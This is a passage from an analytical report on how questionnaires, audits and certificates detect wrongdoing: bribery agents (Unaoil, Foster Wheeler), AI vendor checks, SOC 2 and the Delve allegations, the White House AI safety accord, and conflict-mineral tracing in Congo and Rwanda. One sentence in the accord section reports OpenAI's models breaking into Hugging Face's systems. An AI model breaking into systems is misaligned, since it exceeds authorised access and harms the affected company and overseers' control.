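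The leak did more to expose the scheme than to secure convictions. Spotlight on Corruption's *The Unaoil Bribery Scandal* (2022) reports that one of Unaoil's partners in Iraq pleaded guilty in London, but that the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of two other men because prosecutors had withheld documents from the defence.

### Foster Wheeler's warnings

At least one company, the engineering group Foster Wheeler, had checked Unaoil and turned it down more than four years before the leak. *In the Matter of Amec Foster Wheeler Limited* (2021), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the case. Foster Wheeler wanted to enter the Brazilian oil and gas market. The order gives the participants' roles but not their names, and JD Supra identifies the one it calls the Monaco Intermediary Company as Unaoil.

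In November 2011 an outside consultant reported to Foster Wheeler on Unaoil's associations and business practices, including possible breaches of US and UK sanctions. Foster Wheeler declined to hire Unaoil. If Vermeulen's dates are right, Unaoil held a TRACE certificate at the time, so the two reviews were a small, unplanned version of the re-inspection method, and they gave opposite results. They show that a separate investigation for a single client could find reasons for refusal despite the certificate. They don't prove that the consultant was better at finding bribery, because the concerns went beyond bribery and many other companies hired Unaoil.

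Foster Wheeler later paid bribes anyway, through people connected to the firm it had rejected. The contract was to design a fertiliser plant for Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. The sales manager of a New York clothing shop introduced an Italian agent affiliated with Unaoil to Foster Wheeler's outgoing chairman. The chairman passed the agent's details to the acting chief executive with the remark "I obviously have no idea of his legitimacy".

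From then on, every one of the six steps produced a warning:

- Business reason. Foster Wheeler's country manager in Brazil did not think the Italian could help, and later warned colleagues to avoid "the path he offers".
- References. A due diligence report in May 2012 could not corroborate the Italian's past work.
- Outside searches. The same report linked him to Unaoil. Foster Wheeler decided not to engage him, but it had already given him an interim contract, against its own policy, and did not cancel it. He worked on the project until it ended.
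- Questionnaire. The Italian introduced a small Brazilian engineering firm to act as the official agent. On its questionnaire, this firm attached a yellow sticky note that mentioned his continuing role. A Foster Wheeler director told the country manager to remove the note before submitting the form, and the firm passed.
- Contract terms. The head of Foster Wheeler's British subsidiary told a company lawyer that he did not want to alter the standard agency agreement, because he was concerned that the Italian might have promised money to someone at Petrobras.
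- Monitoring of payments. The Brazilian firm sent four quarterly reports, none of which described any meaningful work. Foster Wheeler's subsidiary still paid it about $1.1 million.

The SEC counts the whole $1.1 million as bribes, but in July 2013 the two agents discussed splitting 80% of it between themselves. The SEC infers that the other 20% was probably for Petrobras officials.

The commission was only 2%, so the rate itself would not have looked suspicious. Bribes are often small relative to the deal. In 29 of the 55 cases where the OECD knew both the bribe and the transaction's value, the bribe was less than 5% of that value. A rule that flags only unusually high commissions would therefore miss many bribes.

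Foster Wheeler's screening did quite well at detection. It flagged two of the three intermediaries, and the third passed only after a director tampered with the evidence. But the screening did not prevent the bribes, because the people who received the warnings wanted the contract. It would still count as a success under a regime that measures only how many suppliers the checks flag.

### Whether certification lowers bribery

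A company can also pay an outside body to certify its own anti-bribery programme. The best-known standard is ISO 37001, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2016. It requires a policy, a compliance function, risk assessments, checks on business partners, financial controls and internal audits. The certifier examines whether the company has these arrangements and follows them, but a certificate does not mean that the company pays no bribes.

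No study appears to show convincingly whether ISO 37001 certification or the screening of agents reduces bribery. Certification is hard to study because companies choose whether to seek it, so those with certificates may have been more honest to begin with, or may be trying to recover from a scandal. Prosecution counts are also an unreliable measure, because a good programme may lead a company to discover and report more of its own bribes. A fair test would need to offer certification to a random selection of willing companies, then examine the payments of both those selected and those not.

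The OECD's report includes some companies that reported themselves after a whistleblower alerted them to bribes. Only one of these had an ethics or compliance system when the bribery took place. This is very weak evidence that such systems prevent bribery, because the OECD did not count how many comparable companies had a system and paid no bribes.

### What questionnaires are still good for

Questionnaires may discourage some corrupt agents from applying, because an agent that has to name its owners and sign a declaration might prefer a client that doesn't ask. This effect is almost impossible to observe, though there is a hint of it in the Foster Wheeler case. The Italian agent suggested that Unaoil could receive his payments if that was simpler than investigating him, and falsely claimed that Unaoil had just passed Foster Wheeler's checks, a lie that anyone at headquarters could have exposed.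 He evidently saw due diligence as an obstacle, but thought he could get round it by lying.

A false signed answer can also help the client end the contract and may help a prosecutor prove intent, but only after someone discovers the lie by other means. Even then, prosecutors may have better charges to bring. The Ahsanis' single count covered conspiracy to pay bribes, launder money, and destroy or falsify records. JD Supra's commentary mentions lying in a business reference only as a possible new offence.

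The strongest argument for questionnaires is that they catch careless agents. Some don't know that a "gift" to a customs officer is illegal, or see no harm in employing an official's cousin, and will say so when asked. The company can then explain the rules or find someone else. Even a corrupt agent may disclose more than it should. Foster Wheeler obtained the sticky note, a written warning, just by sending out a form.

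Companies can protect such answers cheaply by having the agent send the form straight to the compliance staff, who keep the original and choose the referees themselves from the agent's past contracts. At Foster Wheeler this might not have been enough, because some of the company's lawyers already knew that the Italian would keep a role in the project. The company also needed someone who gained nothing from the sale and had the power to stop the payments.

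## Questionnaires and certificates for AI vendors

Buyers check AI vendors much as companies check sales agents, with questionnaires and certificates. Unaoil got its certificate by lying to the reviewer, and an AI vendor could do the same. Many AI vendors also could not answer accurately even if they tried, because they have built their products on another company's model and know little about it.

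### What buyers were asking in 2025 and 2026

No single form dominates. The main examples vary from a couple of questions to a few hundred.

- The White House budget office issued two memoranda on buying AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, tells US agencies to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, deals with large language models. It tells agencies to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad output.
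- The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many US agencies, proposed a clause in March 2026 that would make contractors disclose the AI systems they use and limit them to American ones.
- The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, are terms that a public body can copy into a contract. The supplier promises to manage risks, document its data and keep logs, and the buyer gets a right to audit. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for the rest.
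- The UK's Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, suggests questions for tenders. One asks whether the bidder used AI to write its bid, and another whether the product or service on offer uses AI.
- The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a long questionnaire based on a list of 243 controls for AI systems. A typical question asks whether the vendor has established, documented, approved, communicated, applied, evaluated and maintained its policies on some subject. Vendors can publish their answers in a public registry.

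A small firm could answer the UK questions in a minute, while the Cloud Security Alliance's would take it days. The Alliance's questions give a much better picture of how well organised the vendor is. They are less useful for exposing a prohibited practice, because a vendor that secretly runs a forbidden model can truthfully say that it has an approved policy on choosing models.

The US memoranda call for documents, which give more detail than a yes-or-no answer. But the executive order behind M-26-04 directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or other sensitive technical data where practicable. An agency may therefore receive a description of the model but nothing it can inspect. The EU clauses come closest to an outside check because they include a right to audit, but the buyer learns nothing from that right unless it pays someone to carry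 out an audit.

### Eight questions

The table lists questions that are typical of vendor questionnaires and certificates, or that a buyer would need to add to look for prohibited practices. The answers are judgements about an ordinary vendor that builds on another company's model.

| Question | Does the vendor know? | Does it gain by lying? | Can the buyer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the product use AI? | Usually, unless a subcontractor added it | A little, by avoiding further questions | Often, from how the product behaves |
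| Which base model does it use, and who made it? | Yes, unless it resells a finished product | A lot, if the buyer bans that model or country | Partly, with technical tests |
| Where did the training data come from? | Only for data it added itself | Yes, if someone took the data unlawfully | Hardly ever |
| Will you train models on our data? | Yes | Yes, because the data is valuable | Rarely, from outside |
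| Can the product do anything the law forbids, such as infer employees' emotions? | Not always | Yes, since the true answer could end the sale | Partly, by testing |
| Do you have a policy against misuse? | Yes | No, because writing one is cheap | Yes, by reading it |
| Do any customers use the product for forbidden purposes? | Only if it monitors them | Yes, since it would lose those customers | Almost never |
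| Has an outside auditor examined you? | Yes | Not much, if a certificate is easy to buy | Yes for the certificate, rarely for the work behind it |

The answers that are easiest for a buyer to check are mostly those a vendor has least reason to lie about. The extreme case is whether the vendor has a policy against misuse. Any vendor can write one in a few hours, so almost all vendors, honest or not, will say yes, and the answer won't help the buyer tell them apart.

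Wording the questions more precisely helps a little. Suppose a government department's tender excludes anything built on a DeepSeek model, and a vendor offers a tool that summarises letters from the public. When the department asks about the tool's model, the vendor replies that it is proprietary and was tuned by the vendor's own engineers on government correspondence. That could be an honest description of a DeepSeek model that the vendor downloaded and adjusted. But if the department asks for the name and version of every model the product is derived from, a vendor that used DeepSeek has to name it or lie.

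Buyers can also improve the policy question by asking for a number. They might ask a vendor with thousands of customers how many it suspended for misuse last year, and what those customers had done. If the vendor answers none, its customers may be unusually well behaved, but it is more likely that nobody has looked for misuse. Even an invented number would be of some use, because an auditor could later compare it with the vendor's records.

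Rewording a question doesn't help if the vendor doesn't know the answer. A ten-person firm selling a chatbot to schools may not know whether the base model's developer scraped its training data from pirated books. The firm will either leave the question blank or repeat what the developer has published.

### What the model developers disclose

The questionnaires rely on developers publishing more than they do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores leading developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

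The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. It matters more to a buyer that developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release. A buyer therefore gets the least help with provenance and downstream use, two of the three things it most needs to find out.

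IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose far more and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to large companies that expect paperwork. But the index measures how open the disclosures are, not whether they are true. A developer would gain points for describing an unlawful source of data, and might gain the same points for describing a false source in convincing detail.

### When defence contractors marked themselves

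Nobody has published a comparison of AI vendors' questionnaire answers with what the vendors actually do. The closest test of self-certification among technology suppliers comes from the US defence industry, where contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 cyber security requirements.

At first, a defense contractor simply accepted the duty to meet security requirements when it signed the contract. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general examined a small number of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements they had accepted. Some lacked basic protections such as strong passwords and a second login step. The sample was too small to show how common these failures were.

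From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A contractor that meets every requirement scores 110. It loses one, three or five points for each requirement it misses, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. The rule set no minimum score, so a contractor could report a poor one and still bid, which should have made it easier to report honestly.

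MORSECORP, a defence technology company in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. The company left the old score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It admitted these facts in a settlement that the Justice Department announced in March 2025, and paid $4.6 million.

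Later that year, Georgia Tech, a university with large defence research contracts, agreed to pay $875,000 in a settlement without admitting liability. The government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, while the laboratory doing the work lacked required protections.

Officials had no reason to look more closely at a score of 98 or 104, and both cases began with whistleblowers' lawsuits. The cases therefore can't show how many other contractors inflated their scores, but they do show that a self-assessment can be far from the truth even when the form is precise. MORSECORP's score was wrong by 246 points on a 313-point scale.

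The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Many of those with more sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years, a requirement the department scheduled to take general effect on 10 November 2026. Government assessors examine the few contractors at the highest level. A senior official at each contractor must also confirm every year that it still complies, which gives prosecutors a named person to question.

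The contractor chooses and pays its outside assessor, so the system still has a conflict of interest, although it bars assessors from certifying a company they helped prepare. Assessors all work from the same 110 requirements, so a second assessor can repeat the work and see what the first one missed.

AI questionnaires would probably do worse than the defence scores. An assessor can see whether a laptop requires a second login step, but has no equally simple way to check whether a model was trained on unlawfully collected photographs, and no agreed list of requirements to assess the model against.

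### What a SOC 2 report and an ISO 42001 certificate cover

Many AI vendors answer a questionnaire by attaching a certificate. The two certificates that buyers see most often have different origins, and neither was designed to find prohibited practices.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls over data. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. For example, the auditor might pick 20 people who left the company during that time and check that the company closed each account.

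An audited company chooses which of its systems the report covers, and it can leave out its suppliers. A chatbot vendor's report might therefore cover its offices, staff accounts and customer database but exclude the company that runs the model. A clean report would then be decent evidence that a former employee can't read the buyer's files, but it would contain nothing about where the model came from, what it can do, or who else uses it.

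ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, a company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and their effects on people, and set rules for its data and suppliers. An auditor from a certification body reads the company's records and interviews staff, then returns for a shorter visit in each of the next two years.

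A certification auditor examines a vendor's procedures and does not normally test the product. The auditor checks a sample of records within a scope the vendor proposed. If the vendor sells software that scores call-centre workers' moods, an alert auditor may ask how the vendor dealt with the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work. But the vendor could have good procedures for the systems inside the scope and sell the mood-scoring software from a subsidiary outside it.

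Some newer certificates include tests of the product. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and repeats the technical tests every quarter. These tests provide evidence of how the product behaves, which the older certificates lack. Repeating the tests will help more if they change, so that vendors can't prepare for them as Florida's restaurants did for familiar inspectors.

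### Delve and the 494 reports

Even a narrow certificate is of some use if the auditor did the work. In March 2026 a group of customers accused Delve, an American start-up, of arranging certificates for which auditors had not done the work.

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It promised to cut hundreds of hours of work to about ten. In December 2025, someone emailed several hundred of its clients to say that their audit reports were fraudulent and were exposed in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. An employee of one client then compared notes with people at other clients and published the results under a pseudonym in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026).

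The article describes a product in which clients mostly clicked "accept". According to deepdelver, the software supplied:

- minutes of board meetings that had never taken place;
- ten standard risks, the same for every client, to serve as the company's own risk assessment;
- three ready-made "security incidents" for an exercise in responding to them;
- a public web page listing the company's security measures, which a client could publish before doing any work.

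According to the web page, the author's company had undergone a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in, but it had only run an automated scan. The page also listed a data recovery exercise that the company had never done. The most serious accusation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and the audit firms signed them. The author believes that almost all of Delve's recent clients had used one of two audit firms.

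*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the cyber security research firm IANS, reports that 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports had nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions in all 259 Type II reports were word-for-word identical, including a sentence with a word missing.

Delve denied the accusations. It said that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, and that clients can choose their own auditor. It also said that what the critics called pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates.

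The repeated wording doesn't show that nobody tested the controls, since professional standards dictate much of what an auditor's opinion contains and honest firms reuse their own text. A shared mistake shows that the reports came from a common template, which is compatible with Delve's defence. Identical conclusions for 259 companies are harder to explain, since some should have had exceptions to report. The accusation that the conclusions existed before the observation period had ended would be decisive if true, but proving it requires dated drafts and the auditors' working papers. IANS treated the allegations as unproven.

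The author's company worried that its evidence would never pass an audit, and Delve reassured it that no client had ever failed one. If that was true, a buyer that received one of these reports would be as uncertain about the vendor as before, even if the auditors did some work.

One client, the author's company, knew that the ready-made policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway, because correcting them would have taken a week. It also published the security page, "enabling us to close deals based on misrepresented security claims". Its staff were busy, the form was already filled in, and a larger customer wanted a certificate. Anyone running a due diligence regime who expects lies only from determined violators will underestimate how many false answers it receives.

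Price competition makes this worse. Delve first quoted the author's company $15,000. When the company mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. An auditor who spends weeks testing controls will struggle to match that price. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the audit business, argues for rules partly because careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

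A buyer with a single SOC 2 report could not have noticed the pattern, which the leak exposed by putting hundreds of reports side by side. A bank or government department with 200 software suppliers already has a similar collection on file and could compare the reports in an afternoon. If 30 vendors' reports are missing the same word, the buyer should ask the auditor for its test records.

IANS suggests simple checks for companies that want to know whether their own certificates are sound, and a buyer could adapt them. One is to pick five to ten controls at random and ask for the current evidence behind each. Another is to ask the compliance software supplier, "What does your auditor access, and at what stage?" IANS also advises finding out how many clients the auditor takes on each year, since a handful of staff who sign hundreds of reports can't have tested much.

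### The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire

The largest developers have so far had few outside auditors of any kind for the safety of their models. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have four layers of protection:

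1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyber attacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
2. an internal team that checks the controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

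The Accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The companies agreed the first dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

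An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditor also has no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

The auditor's scope is also unclear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, which is similar to a SOC 2 examination. The December wording could mean that the auditor monitors the models themselves. An accountant could assess controls by reading the company's procedures and checking a sample of test records, but monitoring a model for dangerous abilities requires engineers who can run their own tests on it, preferably on versions without the usual safeguards.

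The reported terms don't specify how much access the auditors will get or what they will be paid. Each company will hire and presumably pay its own auditor, an arrangement that has made auditors lenient in other industries. Desai adds that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then report that they work. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the omissions are real. CMMC already bars assessors from assessing work they advised on, and the six companies could put the same rule in their contracts.

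Auditors' access to staff and internal messages may matter as much as their access to the models. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months earlier and that the company ignored them. An auditor who read only the written procedures would probably have missed those warnings, but private interviews with engineers might have revealed them.

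Even a thorough audit may be of little use to a buyer, because the Accord sends the auditor's findings to the company's own board and does not promise customers a copy. An earlier set of voluntary commitments, which AI companies made to the White House in 2023, had a similar weakness. Researchers later scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have protected their weights well without publishing anything about it, but an outsider could not tell them apart from companies that had done nothing.

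A buyer with enough purchasing power can ask for more than the Accord requires. Before signing a large contract, it could demand the auditor's full report, a list of what the auditor did not examine, and disclosure of how much the auditor earned from the developer for other work. Smaller buyers will mostly have to rely on what developers choose to publish.

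## Tracing inputs to their source: conflict minerals

Foster Wheeler had to investigate a handful of agents, all of whom wanted its business. A company tracing its materials has to learn about businesses several steps up its supply chain that it has never dealt with and that have no obligation to answer its questions. Buyers who want to know which base model or training data is inside an AI product face much the same problem. Companies listed in the United States have reported on conflict minerals every year since 2014, so there is a long public record of attempts at this kind of tracing.

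### From a capacitor back to a mine

Manufacturers use the metal tantalum mainly in capacitors, which store electrical charge in phones, computers and cars. Tantalum comes from coltan ore, much of which miners dig by hand in eastern Congo. In a press release carried by allAfrica (2026), the campaign group Global Witness warns that demand from AI and data centres could worsen the harm from this mining.

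Suppose a company that builds AI servers wants to know where the tantalum in one capacitor came from. The route back might look like this:

1. An assembler made the circuit board and sold it to the server company.
2. A capacitor manufacturer sold the part to the assembler, perhaps through a distributor. About five manufacturers dominate this market.
3. A smelter, probably in China, extracted the tantalum and sold it to the capacitor manufacturer as powder or wire.
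4. An international trader, based in the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong, sold the coltan to the smelter.
5. An exporter in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, sold it to the trader.
6. Local traders brought the exporter bags of coltan from one or more mines.

The server company deals only with the assembler, so it sends the assembler a questionnaire. The assembler sends the same form to its own suppliers, and they send it to theirs, until someone can name the smelter. Each company then merges its suppliers' smelter lists into one and sends it back up the chain. According to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), about 95% of the companies that report to the SEC survey their suppliers, and nearly all of those use a standard form from the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body.

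The resulting list is often a poor guide to which smelters supplied any one product. Some suppliers name every smelter behind everything they sell, so the list may include smelters that supplied no metal for the capacitor. Some distributors refuse to answer because they did not make the part. About 43% of reporting companies said incomplete or inaccurate answers were a problem.

The survey stops at the smelter because smelters mix ore from different places, and nobody can then tell which mine the metal came from. There are also few smelters, so auditing them is far more practical than auditing hundreds of remote mines. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026) identifies eight smelters that processed most of the coltan Rwanda exported between January 2023 and September 2025.

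Two other tools are meant to cover the route from the mine to the smelter. The first is a numbered tag that an official fastens to each bag of ore at a mine that inspectors have found to be free of armed groups. Buyers can follow the number as far as the point of export. The main tagging scheme in Rwanda has been ITSCI, which the tin and tantalum industries set up. Officials of the state mining board are supposed to attach the tags.

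The second tool is the smelter audit. RMI's audit programme examines how a smelter buys ore and checks its origin. If the smelter buys from high-risk places, it must also assess whether the mines could plausibly have produced what they sold, and the auditor reviews that assessment. RMI publishes a list of the smelters that pass, and companies compare it with the names from their surveys. About 79% of reporting companies use data from such programmes.

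Each check depends on an earlier one. The server company relies on RMI's list, the auditor relies largely on the smelter's documents, and the smelter relies on the tags. If someone puts a genuine tag on a bag of smuggled coltan, every later record can match the tag and still identify the wrong mine.

### What companies told the SEC

The companies' reports cover both stages of the SEC's rule. The rule first requires an inquiry into the minerals' country of origin. If the minerals may be from the Congo region, companies must then conduct due diligence, which must also cover whether the minerals benefited armed groups.

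GAO measured the results by reading a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. Its estimates should be within 10 percentage points of the true figures. The table compares these estimates with those for 2015, most of which come from GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016).

| | 2015 filings | 2023 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that reached a preliminary view of origin | 49% | 63% |
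| Companies that went on to due diligence | 79% | 94% |
| Of those, could not determine the source | 67% | 62% |
| Of those, did not determine whether armed groups benefited | about 97% | about 85% |

The rise from 49% to 63% is statistically significant, but it comes from companies that decided their minerals might be from the Congo region, which they can do without identifying a mine. Their share grew from 29% to 47%, while the share that ruled the region out stayed about the same.

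Due diligence has not become clearly better at determining where minerals come from. The previous year's edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals* reported that 53% of companies could not determine the origin, so the figure seems to fluctuate without a trend.

The last row of the table, which matters most for detection, shows that only about 14 companies in the 2023 sample reached a conclusion about armed groups, and all of them concluded that their minerals had not benefited any. Yet when the International Peace Information Service, a research organisation, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023, it found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and 55% of the gold sites. The comparison is rough because many of those mines may not supply American companies, and some companies may have dropped a bad supplier before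 they reported. But if due diligence were finding many minerals that had benefited armed groups, at least a few of the 100 reports should have included such a finding.

Companies also have little reason to look harder. In 2014 a US appeals court ruled that the government could not make them state that a product had "not been found to be DRC conflict free", because this violated their free speech rights. The SEC's staff then advised that a company needs an independent audit of its due diligence only if it calls its products conflict free. No company in the sample did, and only seven of all 1,017 companies filed an audit. In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend action against companies that left out their due diligence. The advice does not bind the SEC, but some companies took it to mean that nobody would enforce the rule.

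The US Department of Commerce was supposed to assess the accuracy of the audits and report by January 2013. Officials told GAO in 2016 that they lacked the knowledge and skills to do so. The department later looked at the 19 audits that companies filed in 2016, but in February 2026 it reported that it had taken no further action on GAO's request for a plan. Congress still has no official estimate of how often these audits are right.

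### Violence in eastern Congo

Congress hoped that the rule would promote peace by cutting off armed groups' money. GAO used data on violent events from 2004 to 2022 to compare the Congolese territories that the rule probably affected most with others nearby. It found no evidence that violence had fallen, and it found that violence had spread around small-scale gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the rule was associated with a 43% to 95% increase in the chance of a violent event in a given month, relative to the average before the Dodd-Frank Act.

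The SEC disagreed with some of these findings and raised concerns about the methods and analysis. GAO made adjustments in response and reported that they did not materially affect its findings. A disclosure rule may do little to limit a war, because armed groups also profit from roadblocks, looting and taxes on crops. Experts told GAO that they would not have expected the rule to reduce violence much by itself.

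The violence figures measure an outcome, so they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. The move towards gold is more relevant to detection. GAO suggests that armed groups fought harder for gold mines partly because gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three metals. If violators can switch to an input that is hard to trace, the checks on the other inputs will look more successful than they are.

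### Coltan from Rubaya

The mines around Rubaya, a town in the eastern Congolese province of North Kivu, supply around 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda's army, captured them in April 2024 and has taxed the coltan ever since. ITSCI had stopped tagging there in December 2023. Coltan mined in Rubaya after the capture therefore helped finance a war, and none of it should have carried a tag. This makes Rubaya a good test of the tags and the smelter audits together.

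Global Witness cites a UN estimate that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024. *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (De Groof, Ndour and colleagues, 2024), the source of that estimate, gives a much lower minimum in its summary, at least 150 tons in total. The exact amount is uncertain, but the report calls the smuggling the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chains recorded to date. The problem has since grown. By late 2025, according to the UN Group of Experts, about half of the coltan from neighbouring South Kivu also came from areas that M23 controlled.

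Global Witness then spent a year following the coltan. Its researchers interviewed more than 70 people, including smugglers, and compared their accounts with customs data.

Four traders said that coltan they had smuggled from Rubaya received ITSCI tags once exporters in Rwanda had bought it. One said the exporter's staff came and attached the tags. Another said he could call the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. A third said he received his tags in a Congolese town near the border. If these accounts are true, the smugglers could get tags without forging anything.

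Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan in the period, and Global Witness found direct evidence that at least five of them, along with two smaller exporters, had bought from Rubaya. Much of this evidence comes from smugglers, who may have had their own reasons to name a company. A researcher tested exporters more directly by posing as a trader with Rubaya coltan to sell. Two of them, Sunrise Metal Company and Rani Mining, offered to buy it and help get it across the border. The offers show that both companies were willing to buy smuggled coltan, but not that they had done so before.

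Several companies deny the allegations. *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says* quotes the head of Boss Mining, one of the five, as saying the company has "never been involved in purchasing coltan from Rubaya". But other investigators have also found smuggling on this route. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) carries an Amnesty International statement that M23 fighters abused miners and trafficked gold and coltan to Rwanda.

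### How the smelter audits performed

All eight smelters that handled Rwandan coltan passed RMI's audit in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness concludes that at least four of them had probably processed coltan connected to the war, and that three of those four had bought it during the period their audits covered. If that is right, the audits failed to detect it at those three smelters. The four smelters deny that their coltan was connected to the war.

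RMI rejects the claim that its audits cannot ensure that smelters are conflict-free. It points out that ore can take a long time to reach a smelter, and says it knows of at least one shipment that sat in a warehouse for more than a year. Auditors may not review some shipments from 2024 and 2025 until 2026. RMI also says that many of the purchases predate the escalation of the war. The delay could well explain some of the misses, but outsiders can't tell how many because RMI would not identify the stored shipment. An audit would also give a buyer little protection if it reached a shipment after the capacitors had been sold.

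According to Global Witness, auditors also usually do not know who else buys from a mine or how much. Suppose a small mine can produce 10 tonnes of coltan a year, and three smelters each buy 8 tonnes in one year with papers from that mine. Each purchase looks plausible, but the total is 24 tonnes, so at least 14 must have come from somewhere else. An auditor who visits one smelter sees only its 8 tonnes and approves the purchase.

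Companies further down the supply chain mostly rely on the same audits. Samsung told Global Witness that it had reviewed its purchases from one of the four smelters and had no concerns, and referred to the smelter's RMI audit. Ericsson also pointed out that the smelters in question had passed their audits. As with TRACE's certificate for Unaoil, one mistaken review can reassure many companies. The European Union recognised RMI's programme under its conflict-minerals regulation in 2025, so importers can now rely on it to show that they have met their legal duties.

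Apple told Global Witness that it had instructed its suppliers to make sure their smelters stopped buying these minerals from Congo and Rwanda, because it feared that industry certification could no longer provide the due diligence required. Smelters mix ore from many countries, so it is unclear how Apple could confirm that they had stopped.

### What ITSCI and Better Mining replied

ITSCI told Global Witness that its system was working, and cited its incident reports, suspensions and checks on whether individual mines could have produced what they sold. It also questioned the UN's estimate of 120 tonnes a month, noting that tagged exports of coltan from Rwanda grew by only about 300 tonnes in 2024, far less than the estimate would suggest.

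In one statement, ITSCI compared the growth in tagged exports in 2024 with other countries' recorded imports from Rwanda, which rose by about 1,000 tonnes. In a later statement, published after a UN report of June 2026, ITSCI reported that tagged coltan exports fell by 13% in 2025 while Rwanda's official exports kept rising. It concluded that the extra coltan could not have come through its scheme.

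These figures are good evidence that a lot of coltan left Rwanda without ITSCI's tags, especially in 2025, but weaker evidence that the tagged bags were clean. Tagged coltan made up almost all of Rwanda's official exports in 2024, and smuggling was already high before M23 arrived, so coltan from Rubaya could have replaced other smuggled ore without raising the total. Records for individual mines might settle the matter, but ITSCI refused to share them with Global Witness, citing confidentiality.

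ITSCI's incident reports are more useful than its totals. In 2025 it reported 70 incidents involving misused tags or implausible quantities. For all seven exporters that Global Witness links directly to Rubaya, it had recorded some concern about the company, its owner or its suppliers. It suspended four of the seven:

- African Panther Resources in March 2025;
- Sunrise Metal Company in April 2025;
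- Space Mining in October 2025;
- Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025.

The respectable detection rate of four out of seven depends on a generous reading of the evidence. The first suspension came 11 months after M23 took the mines, and ITSCI lifted it after three months. The stated reason for the suspensions was poor due diligence, which is easier to establish than smuggling. Global Witness also drew on ITSCI's incident reports in its investigation, so the two lists of suspects are not independent.

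Nobody knows the false alarm rate either. ITSCI also logged incidents about other exporters, some of whom may have been innocent. GAO mentions a tracing organisation in the region that reported 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and classed 159 of them as highly serious. With so many warnings, a buyer needs to know which kinds usually turn out to be true.

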